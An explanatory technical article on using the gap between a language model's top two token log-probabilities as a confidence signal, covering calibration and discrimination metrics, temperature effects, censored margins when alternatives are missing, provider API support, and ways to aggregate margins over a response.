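# Token-Level Confidence Margins as a Basis for Calibrated Self-Reports in Language Models

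## What the margin is and how confidence is scored

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The margin is the log probability of the most probable token minus that of the second most probable. Software outside the model can often read both numbers, and subtracting them takes very little compute. The narrower the margin, the closer the model was to writing something else. The margin can be used to measure how far to trust an answer only if wide margins go with right answers. There are several easily confused ways to check this.

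### From raw scores to a margin

Language models process text in tokens, each of which can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Suppose someone asks a model which planet has the shortest year, offers Venus (A), Mercury (B), Mars (C) and Earth (D), and tells it to reply with one letter. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

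$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With some invented logits, and with every token other than the four letters scoring too low to matter, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Venus | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.179 | −1.72 |
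| B, Mercury | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.801 | −0.22 |
| C, Mars | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.005 | −5.22 |
| D, Earth | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.015 | −4.22 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, in units called nats. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the token. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of B and A, which is 1.5 nats. The logits of B and A also differ by 1.5 because, as Aboulalaâ notes, a log-probability is the logit minus a constant that all the tokens share.

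### An idea from active learning

The margin is older than language models. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next, so that the person's time goes where it helps most. Margin sampling chooses the examples where a classifier's top two classes have the closest scores. *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) credits the definition to Scheffer and colleagues in 2001. Margin sampling typically subtracts probabilities, so it uses a probability gap rather than a margin in nats, but the reasoning is the same. The top probability alone can't distinguish a fairly clear winner, with 0.45 against 0.10 for the next class, from a near tie, with 0.45 against 0.44.

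The margin has a similar use with language models. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) had models label texts for computational social science (CSS). They used the difference between the two highest log-probabilities among the permitted labels to find the labels that a human should check. Both uses require only a ranking of items from least to most certain. Telling a user that an answer is 80% likely to be right requires the number itself to be correct.

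### Why a preference between tokens is not a belief

The model in the example put a probability of 0.801 on B. Aboulalaâ explains that this does not imply 80% confidence that Mercury has the shortest year. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of its training text, and no term in that objective refers to the world. The 0.801 is therefore the probability that B comes next, which is different from the probability that the resulting statement is true. A model's token probabilities could be perfectly calibrated and still be high for a popular falsehood.

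*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token calibration is meaningful when a single token holds the entire response, as an option letter does in a multiple-choice question. For an open question, it is much less clear which probability to read as the model's confidence. A model asked for the capital of France might begin "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability is split between these phrasings even though they all make the same claim.

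Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem. If the model writes a faulty argument ending in Venus, the letter A becomes almost certain at the next step because it fits the preceding text. For this reason, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, separate the likelihood of a text from confidence in its answer.

Philosophers have looked for a rule that connects a model's token probabilities to its degrees of belief. One proposal, which *Are language models rational?* (2024) discusses, is to ask the model whether a proposition holds and take the probability of "yes" as its degree of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) tests rules of this type on the question of whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The probability of "Yes" alone leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding those helps, but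 some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the affirmative and negative totals add up to less than one. Dividing by their combined total fixes that, but it doesn't settle how to treat "probably" and "unsure", which are relevant but neither affirm nor deny. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" also changes the probabilities. This last problem looks the hardest to engineer away, because limiting answers to a list of permitted letters removes most of the stray tokens but still leaves someone to choose the wording of the question.

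Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that token probabilities should often differ from the chance that the answer is right. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model trained on faithful records of the tosses should give "heads" a probability of 0.7. But a model meant to predict the next toss as accurately as possible should always answer "heads", with a probability of 1. Instruction-tuned models answer questions under something like the second objective, so on this view the common complaint that their token probabilities are overconfident rests on the wrong standard. Wagner and Abend would have models state probabilities explicitly in their output, though they concede that current models often do this badly.

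The argument rules out reading 0.801 as a belief without further evidence, but the margin can still be useful. A barometer reading is not a chance of rain either, but anyone can record how often rain followed each reading. The same kind of record for margins would be useless in the pure case of the coin example, where training has pushed every first choice to a probability of 1 and all the margins are identical. How close real models come to that case has to be measured.

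### Two kinds of self-report

A self-report is a statement of confidence that comes with an answer, such as "80% sure". Outside software can compute the number from the model's log-probabilities and attach it to the answer. The model can also give its stated confidence by writing a number, or a phrase like "fairly sure", in its own text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists a probability written in the model's text as an observable channel separate from the token probabilities.

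Researchers have asked models to state their confidence in various formats. Farr and colleagues used one method that asked for a number from 0 to 100 and another that asked for one of five levels from "no" to "absolute" confidence, which they mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, and also computed a score from the guess's token probabilities. They repeated the computation with three different texts before the guess, so each answer had one stated probability and several computed scores.

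The confidence number a model writes is not guaranteed to match one computed from its token probabilities. A written "80" is made of tokens, each with its own probability, and if the software samples tokens at random, a second run may well produce "90". The software also adds only the chosen token to the text, not its probability, so the model continues from text that has no record of the margin. Some methods combine asking the model with computing a score. In P(True), the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct, then uses software to read the probability of the token "True" instead of having the model write a number.

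### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and, separately, on its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

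The table below shows ten invented answers, six of them right, with two confidence scores for each. The first score spreads over a wide range, and the second clusters just below 1.

| Answer | Right or wrong | Spread score | Bunched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 2 | right | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 3 | right | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.87 | 0.993 |
| 5 | right | 0.76 | 0.996 |
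| 6 | right | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.63 | 0.992 |
| 8 | right | 0.58 | 0.994 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.43 | 0.990 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

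where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number overall. Take five bins of width 0.2 and the spread score. The bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds four answers with an average confidence of 0.93, and three of them are right, so the difference is 0.93 − 0.75 = 0.18. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds three answers averaging 0.70, two of them right, for a difference of 0.033. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds three averaging 0.51, with one right, for 0.177. The remaining bins are empty. So ECE is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.177, which comes to 0.135.

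That figure depends heavily on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same answers give an ECE of 0.271, twice as much, because several bins now hold only one answer and so have an accuracy of either 0 or 1. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the quantity is computed from a sample. Larger samples make the estimate more stable. Kim and Kang, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each setting, found that switching to other estimators of ECE changed their comparison between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027.

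AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The spread score ranks four of these pairs in the wrong order, because answer 4, a confident mistake, outranks three right answers (5, 6 and 8), and answer 7, also wrong, outranks answer 8. The other 20 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

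The bunched score puts every right answer at 0.994 or above and every wrong one at 0.993 or below, so its AUROC is 1. Its calibration is very poor, because average confidence is 0.9945 but only 0.6 of the answers are right, which gives an ECE of 0.39. A reader who saw these confidences would take all ten answers as certain, but a program could remove every mistake with a cut-off between 0.993 and 0.994. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 causes the opposite failure. ECE falls to zero and AUROC to 0.5, so confidence matches accuracy on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

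Kim and Kang note that ECE treats a score as the probability that an answer is correct, whereas AUROC depends only on how the score ranks answers. A margin of 1.5 nats is not a probability, so an analyst can compute AUROC from raw margins but needs a calibration map, a function fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, before measuring calibration. Any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, so rescaling can fix a score whose values are bunched together but not one that ranks answers badly.

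The Brier score, introduced in 1950, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The spread score gets 0.194, the constant 0.6 gets 0.240, and the bunched score gets 0.393 despite its perfect ranking. The Brier score is harder to game than ECE, but a poor result doesn't show whether the scale or the ranking is at fault.

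The risk-coverage curve is more directly relevant when a system may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. With the spread score, answering only the three most confident questions gives a coverage of 30% and no errors. Answering five gives an error rate of 20%, and answering all ten gives 40%. Declining more questions generally lowers the risk, but in a small sample it can sometimes raise it. Here, answering the top four gives a higher error rate (25%) than answering the top five (20%), because the fourth most confident answer is wrong.

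The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by averaging the selective risk over every possible number of answers kept, from only the most confident answer to the full set. The AURC is 0.19 for the spread score and 0.11 for the bunched score. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC above zero here, because the four wrong answers are included as more answers are kept. AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so one model may have a lower AURC than another only because it got more questions right.

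## Computing the margin at one token

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the most probable token and the runner-up, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ their logits. The constant that separates every logit from its log-probability is $\log S$, where $S = \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and it cancels in the subtraction:

$$m = \log p_1 - \log p_2 = (z_1 - \log S) - (z_2 - \log S) = z_1 - z_2$$

The margin is therefore the same whether it is computed from logits or log-probabilities. Some interfaces return raw logits where a developer expects log-probabilities, as Sneiderman (2026) warns in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*. The margin is still correct in that case, although the top probability is not.

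Raising *e* to the power of the margin gives the ratio of the two probabilities. With a margin of 0.69 nats, the first choice is twice as probable as the second. With 2.3 nats it is ten times as probable, and with 4.6 nats it is a hundred times as probable.

### From a margin to a probability

If only two tokens are possible, their probabilities add up to one. Since $p_2 = p_1 e^{-m}$, the top probability is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is the logistic function of the margin. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.818 at a margin of 1.5.

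With more candidates, the margin only fixes a range for the top probability. Suppose there are $K$ candidates. Each of those below the runner-up has a probability somewhere between zero and $p_2$, so the total of 1 lies between $p_1 + p_2$ and $p_1 + (K-1)p_2$. Replacing $p_2$ with $p_1 e^{-m}$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

In the planet question from the previous section, the margin was 1.5 and there were four letters, so the top probability had to lie between 0.599 and 0.818. It was 0.801, near the upper end, because Mars and Earth had little probability.

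| Margin (nats) | Highest possible $p_1$ | Lowest, 4 candidates | Lowest, 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.00001 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.599 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.870 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.18 |

With four candidates, the range of possible probabilities for the top candidate is already narrow at a margin of 3 nats. Over a whole vocabulary, the range is so wide that it is almost uninformative, even at 10 nats. Real distributions are much less flat than the worst case in the last column, but that worst case is one reason to narrow the candidates to the permitted answers before converting the margin to a probability.

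### Margin, gap, top probability and entropy

The same probabilities also give other measures of certainty. The probability gap is $p_1 - p_2$. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, uses all the candidates. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum (1.39 nats for four candidates) when all candidates are equally likely. The table compares two sets of probabilities with the same top value.

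| Measure | 0.60, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (nats) | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| Probability gap | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.97 | 1.11 |

Both answers have the same top probability. The second is more certain by the margin and the gap, because no other candidate is close to its first choice, but the first is more certain by entropy, because nearly all its probability is on two candidates.

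If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, both answers would be right 60% of the time, and only the top probability, of these measures, would correctly score them as equal. The case for the margin therefore depends on the probabilities being somewhat wrong. Suppose a small change in a question's wording can change the gap between two logits by 0.7 nats. That could reverse the first answer, but reversing the second would take a change twice as large. Only tests on answers marked right or wrong can show whether answers with a close runner-up are wrong more often.

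The margin and the gap order this pair the same way, but on different scales. With two candidates, the gap equals $\tanh(m/2)$, which flattens quickly as the margin $m$ grows. The gap is 0.987 at a margin of 5 nats and 0.9999 at 10, which round to 0.99 and 1.00.

Their names are also easy to confuse. CVS Health's *Probability Margin*, part of the documentation for its uqlm library, defines the term as the probability gap averaged over all the tokens of a response. The Scorio library has a single function that computes the margin in nats by default, or the gap if the developer changes a setting. It also averages over tokens by default.

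### The effect of temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more random or less. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before applying softmax, so the margin becomes

$$m_T = \frac{z_1}{T} - \frac{z_2}{T} = \frac{m}{T}$$

A margin of 1.5 becomes 3 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.75 at a temperature of 2. Using the same temperature for every question scales all the margins by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

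Unlike the order of margins, the order of top probabilities can change with temperature. The two answers in the table above both have a top probability of 0.60 when $T$ is 1. When $T$ is 0.5, the second answer's is higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.79. When $T$ is 2, the first answer's is higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.41. The second answer has the larger margin at every temperature.

An interface may compute the log-probabilities it returns either before or after applying the temperature. A developer can find out which by sending the same request at two temperatures and comparing the margins. A margin recorded at an unknown temperature has an unknown scale.

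### Reading an option letter

For a multiple-choice question, the developer requests from the interface the most probable tokens at the position where the answer letter belongs. The list often includes tokens such as "The" or an opening bracket, because the model might start a sentence instead. Only tokens that stand for a permitted answer should count. Discarding the others does not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two that remain, so the margin needs no rescaling.

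The total probability of the permitted letters is still worth checking. If it is only 0.05, the margin describes a choice between letters that the model would rarely have written.

The same letter can also appear as several tokens, since "A" and " A" with a leading space are separate entries in the vocabulary. Suppose the list gives "B" 0.50, " B" 0.30, "A" 0.15 and " A" 0.01. The top two tokens are both B, and the 0.51 nats between them compare an answer with itself. Ignoring the tokens with spaces gives log(0.50/0.15), or 1.20 nats. The right procedure is to add up the probabilities for each letter first:

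$$m = \log(0.50 + 0.30) - \log(0.15 + 0.01) = 1.61$$

Merging requires some judgment, because "A" could also be the English article, as in "A planet's year depends on…". Telling the model to reply with one letter makes this less likely. After merging, dividing each logit by the temperature $T$ no longer divides the margin by exactly $T$.

Many interfaces can force the output into a fixed format to exclude stray tokens, but this can also remove the log-probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request required a fixed data format, although GPT-4.1 returned them. Filtering stray tokens out of the list afterwards avoids this problem.

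If the software samples at random, the letter it writes may not be the most probable one. A self-report about the written answer should then use that letter's log-probability minus that of the most probable other letter. This difference is negative when the other letter is more probable.

### When the runner-up is missing

According to OpenAI's API reference *Create chat completion*, a developer can request log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position, and the API may return fewer. Sneiderman tested how much such limits matter by running four models on rented or owned hardware, collecting up to about 99,000 log-probabilities per position, and then shortening the lists. On multiple-choice questions, five tokens gave the same calibration error as the full list. In open-ended text, a list of 20 left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five.

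The missing tail affects entropy, but the margin is still exact if the list includes the top two candidates. When only one permitted letter appears, the margin cannot be computed from the list. This tends to happen when one letter is far more probable than the others, so the missing margins are mostly the widest ones.

An absent runner-up still has a limit on its probability. It can't be more probable than the least probable token in the list, and it can't have more than the probability that the whole list leaves over. With $p_k$ for the lowest probability in the list and $R$ for the list's total, the margin must satisfy

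$$m \;\ge\; \log p_1 - \log \min(p_k,\; 1 - R)$$

Suppose the five most probable tokens are "B" at 0.970, "The" at 0.012, "Answer" at 0.006, "I" at 0.004 and "(" at 0.003. The other answer letters are not on the list, so each has a probability of at most 0.003, and the margin is at least log(0.970/0.003), or 5.78 nats. If each letter has two token variants, both could be missing from the list, with a combined probability of up to 0.006. But all the tokens outside the list total only 0.005, so the margin is at least log(0.970/0.005), or 5.27 nats.

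Sometimes the interface returns only the written token and its probability $p_1$. Any other token can then have a probability of at most $1 - p_1$, so the margin is at least $\log\bigl(p_1/(1-p_1)\bigr)$. For $p_1 = 0.970$, this lower bound is 3.48 nats.

Statisticians call a value like this censored. When a clinical trial ends while a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived longer than the trial lasted. Recording the survival time as zero would be wrong, and so is recording the margin as zero here. Scorio does this for any position with a single candidate, which ranks some of the model's most confident answers among its least confident.

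An extreme placeholder value also gives a misleading margin. OpenAI uses −9999.0 for a token outside the 20 most likely, and a program that treated this as the runner-up's log-probability would report a margin of almost ten thousand nats. Using the lower bound as if it were exact causes a smaller error, but the bound depends on the length of the list, so the same answer would get a different margin if the developer requested more alternatives.

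It is safer to store the bound with a flag marking it as one. The bound will often be enough to decide whether to accept an answer. If a system accepts any answer with a margin above 3 nats, it can accept one with a lower bound of 5.78 nats without knowing the exact margin.

When the exact value matters, the developer can request a longer list or try OpenAI's `logit_bias` setting, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same number to all four letters' logits would keep the differences between them and could bring the missing letters into the list. But this works only if the interface computes the returned log-probabilities after adding the bias. OpenAI says only that it adds the bias before sampling, so a developer would have to test this.

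### Which providers return log-probabilities

Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much text a model generates to work out a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability fields from any request with an effort other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so log-probabilities are unavailable for those two. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept "none" either, so they presumably return no log-probabilities if the GPT-6 rule also applies to them.

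The restriction predates GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* sets the same condition for GPT-5.2, and the first GPT-5 models raised an error at every setting. In effect, OpenAI's current models give a margin only when they answer without reasoning first. A developer who wants both reasoning and a margin has to take the answer from one request and the margin from another, and the two requests may produce different answers.

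OpenAI's reference attributes a sample response to GPT-6 Sol with the effort set to "none", but the sample's timestamp is from December 2023, so an older model probably produced the numbers. The first token is "Hello", with a log-probability of −0.317, and the runner-up is "Hi", with −1.319, so the margin is 1.00 nats. Later in the greeting, the token " I" leads its runner-up by 13.6 nats, because the preceding words leave almost no other choice.

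The interfaces have sometimes returned less than OpenAI's rules suggest. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the written token but failed with a server error when users requested two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 handled requests for up to five. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had started to work with 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. During such a fault, every margin from the affected models is censored.

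Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and said this was intended. Another developer, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no fields for them in Google's newer Interactions interface. Anthropic's documentation in 2025 listed `logprobs` among the request fields that its interface ignores.

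Models with downloadable weights are much easier to work with. Together AI, which hosts such models, offers up to 20 alternatives per token. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run these models directly and read as many log-probabilities as they like. Sneiderman did this with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

### P(True) as a margin

P(True), the probability of "True" when a model judges a proposed answer, uses the same arithmetic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. To leave out stray tokens, the developer divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False", and the result is the logistic function of a margin:

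$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}})}}$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.62 and "False" has 0.18, the margin is 1.24 nats and P(True) is 0.775. P(True) is higher than 0.62 because it excludes the 0.20 that went to other tokens. The margin here is signed, so when "False" is more probable, the margin is negative and P(True) is below 0.5.

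The ordinary margin compares an answer with the next most likely one, whereas P(True) compares "True" and "False" as judgments of a single answer. P(True) therefore works for answers longer than one token, but it requires a second request. As with the ordinary margin, the developer has to merge "True", " True" and "true", and a missing "False" gives only a lower bound.

### The logit ratio

*MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of the top two logits, rather than their difference, to speed up speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all at once. When the target always picks its most probable token, the strict form of this check rejects any draft token that isn't the target's top choice. MARS also accepts the target's second choice if the ratio $r = z_2/z_1$ is above 0.9. In one of the paper's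 examples, the draft model proposes "lovely" where the target's top choice is "nice", and MARS accepts "lovely" because the ratio is 0.911. In another, the draft model proposes "work" where the target's top choice is "walk", and MARS rejects "work" because the ratio is only 0.728.

Song and colleagues argue that softmax exaggerates small differences when the logits are large, which makes the model look more certain than it is. The ratio compensates by changing how wide a margin counts as a tie. A ratio above 0.9 is the same condition as

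$$m < 0.1 \times z_1$$

A margin counts as a tie if it is below 2 nats when the top logit is 20, or below 3 nats when the top logit is 30. At a margin of 3 nats, the first choice is still about 20 times as probable as the second.

They chose the cut-off of 0.9 by experiment. On coding and mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, they tried cut-offs from 0.84 to 0.96. Higher cut-offs always reduced speed, and accuracy was usually best near 0.9. In Chinese-to-English translation with Qwen3-32B, a cut-off of 0.9 scored 29.76 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was close to the 30.01 from ordinary decoding. A cut-off of 0.84 lowered the score to 26.28.

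However, the ratio has a basic flaw as a measure of confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the ratio, but it leaves every probability the same because the constant cancels in softmax. The top two logits in the planet question were 6.0 and 4.5, with a ratio of 0.75, so MARS would reject the second choice. Adding 10 to every logit raises the ratio to 14.5/16.0, or 0.906. MARS would now accept the second choice, although the probabilities and the margin of 1.5 are unchanged.

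The ratio also misses changes that matter. Doubling every logit leaves it at 0.75, but the margin doubles to 3 nats and the first choice goes from 4.5 times as probable as the second to 20 times. Song and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage because they distrust the scale of the logits. That is reasonable if the scale is badly off, but the ratio still depends on the arbitrary constant.

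A MARS cut-off tuned on one model can still work well on that model, because the model's weights determine its logits, including any constant added to all of them. On Qwen3-8B, MARS raised the average speed from 2.96 to 3.23 times that of ordinary decoding. But the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so two models could give identical probabilities to every text and still have different ratios. Song and colleagues measured speed and output quality but did not test whether the ratio predicts which answers are right.

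A developer who has only log-probabilities can't compute the ratio. Dividing the log-probability of A (−1.72) by that of B (−0.22) gives 7.8, far outside the range from 0 to 1 that MARS relies on.

### What sets the size of the margin

Just before the logits, the network has a long list of numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this by the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. Some models also add a constant for each token. Without those constants, the margin is

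$$m = (w_1 - w_2) \cdot h = \lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the rows for the top two tokens, $h$ is the hidden state and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and the difference of the rows. Tokens with nearly identical rows can't have a wide margin between them, whatever the text before them.

The hidden state in this formula has already gone through a final normalization. In a common version, the network divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. This gives the hidden state a roughly fixed length, so a larger component in one direction means smaller components in the others.

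*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" that work through this normalization step. These last-layer neurons have large weights but write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. They do increase the hidden state's norm, and the normalization then shrinks everything else in it.

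As an invented example, suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 8, and the part that doesn't, at right angles to it, has length 6. The total length is 10, so after scaling to length 1 the first part is 0.8. If an entropy neuron increases the second part to 15, the total becomes 17 and the first part is only 0.47 after scaling. Every margin falls by 41%, so 1.5 nats becomes 0.88, and the most probable token stays the same. Raising the temperature would have the same effect, but the network can vary the amount from token to token.

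Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons can widen or narrow the margin between two tokens, depending on which is more common, and can change which has the higher logit.

Later work by Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), *Calibration Across Layers*, looked beyond the last layer in several open-weight models tested on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In the upper layers, they found a phase in which confidence changed after the answer had stopped changing. They also found that shifting the hidden state slightly in one direction improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

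A model's margins can therefore widen or narrow without changing its accuracy. This fits Together AI's advice not to compare the size of log-probabilities across model families. A margin of 3 nats may correspond to few errors in one model and many in another, and a new version of the same model may need to be checked again.

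## Which tokens to read and how to combine them

A response usually contains many tokens, and each has its own margin. Suppose a model answers the planet question with a sentence, "Mercury orbits fastest, so the answer is B." These are invented margins for its ten tokens:

| Token | Runner-up | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Venus | 1.2 |
| orbits | has | 0.3 |
| fastest | closest | 0.9 |
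| , | . | 0.5 |
| so | making | 1.1 |
| the | B | 2.6 |
| answer | correct | 4.8 |
| is | : | 6.0 |
| B | A | 7.5 |
| . | ! | 3.1 |

Several methods reduce this column to one number. The answer token alone gives 7.5 nats, which makes B about 1,800 times as probable as A. The mean over all ten tokens is 2.8 nats, a ratio of about 16. The minimum is 0.3 nats, at "orbits", where the model came close to writing "has". Another method takes the lowest average over a short sliding window. With a window of three tokens, that average is 0.57 nats, over "orbits", "fastest" and the comma after them.

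None of these scores is the 1.2-nat margin at "Mercury", where the model chose between planets. After that word, B is almost the only letter that fits, just as A would be after "Venus". A person can see which token determined the answer in this sentence, but software would have trouble finding that token in a long response.

### The answer span

When the answer is longer than one token, a natural choice is to average over the tokens that make it up. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, did this with the probability gap. They started ten responses to each question, one from each of the ten most probable first tokens, and let the model continue each by always choosing the most probable next token. They then scored each response by

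$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\bigl(p_{1,t} - p_{2,t}\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ tokens of the final answer, and kept the response with the highest score. They named the method CoT-decoding, after "chain of thought", the usual term for reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

One of their questions is how much 16 glasses cost if one glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of that. The default response from Google's PaLM-2 Large was "$60.00", with a Δ of 0.029. The response that began with "We" included the arithmetic and the correct answer, 64, with a Δ of 0.994.

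On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, choosing the response with the highest Δ gave 72% accuracy. Ordinary decoding gave 44%, and choosing by the average log-probability of the whole response gave 51%. Choosing by the top probability over the same answer tokens did slightly worse than choosing by Δ.

However, 88% of the responses with the highest Δ contained written reasoning, which PaLM-2 often skipped by default, so the score worked largely by finding the responses that had any reasoning. Current models usually reason when a problem needs it, so the result is weak evidence that the gap can separate right from wrong answers when every response contains reasoning. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) later used the same average as a confidence score in post-training.

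Software also has to find the answer in a response before scoring it. Wang and Zhou suggested either taking the last number in the response, or appending "So the answer is", letting the model continue, and looking for the matching text in the original response. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) tested a shortcut that scores the model's continuation instead. On two sets of arithmetic problems, this often removed most of the gain over ordinary decoding, and on a task about sports it lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

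Averaging over the span can also hide uncertainty at the token that determines the answer. Suppose a model answers "Kuala Lumpur" with a margin of 0.4 nats at "Kuala", where the runner-up was "Jakarta", and 9 nats at "Lumpur", where no other token was likely. The mean is 4.7 nats, a probability ratio of about 110, although the choice of city was nearly a tie. Averaging distorts the probability gap less because the gap can't exceed 1. If only two candidates matter at each token, the gaps are about 0.20 and 1.00, for an average of 0.60. For names like this, the margin at the first token that distinguishes the candidates is a better guide than either average.

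### Filler tokens in a long response

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole response, but this falls quickly with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and fifty give 0.005. Averaging the log-probabilities, or the margins, removes this length penalty, but it gives the tokens that state the answer no more weight than any others.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested self-consistency, which means sampling many responses to a question and returning the most common answer. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with 64 samples per question from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. But it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the individual questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, because voting reinforces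 a wrong answer when that answer is the model's most common one.

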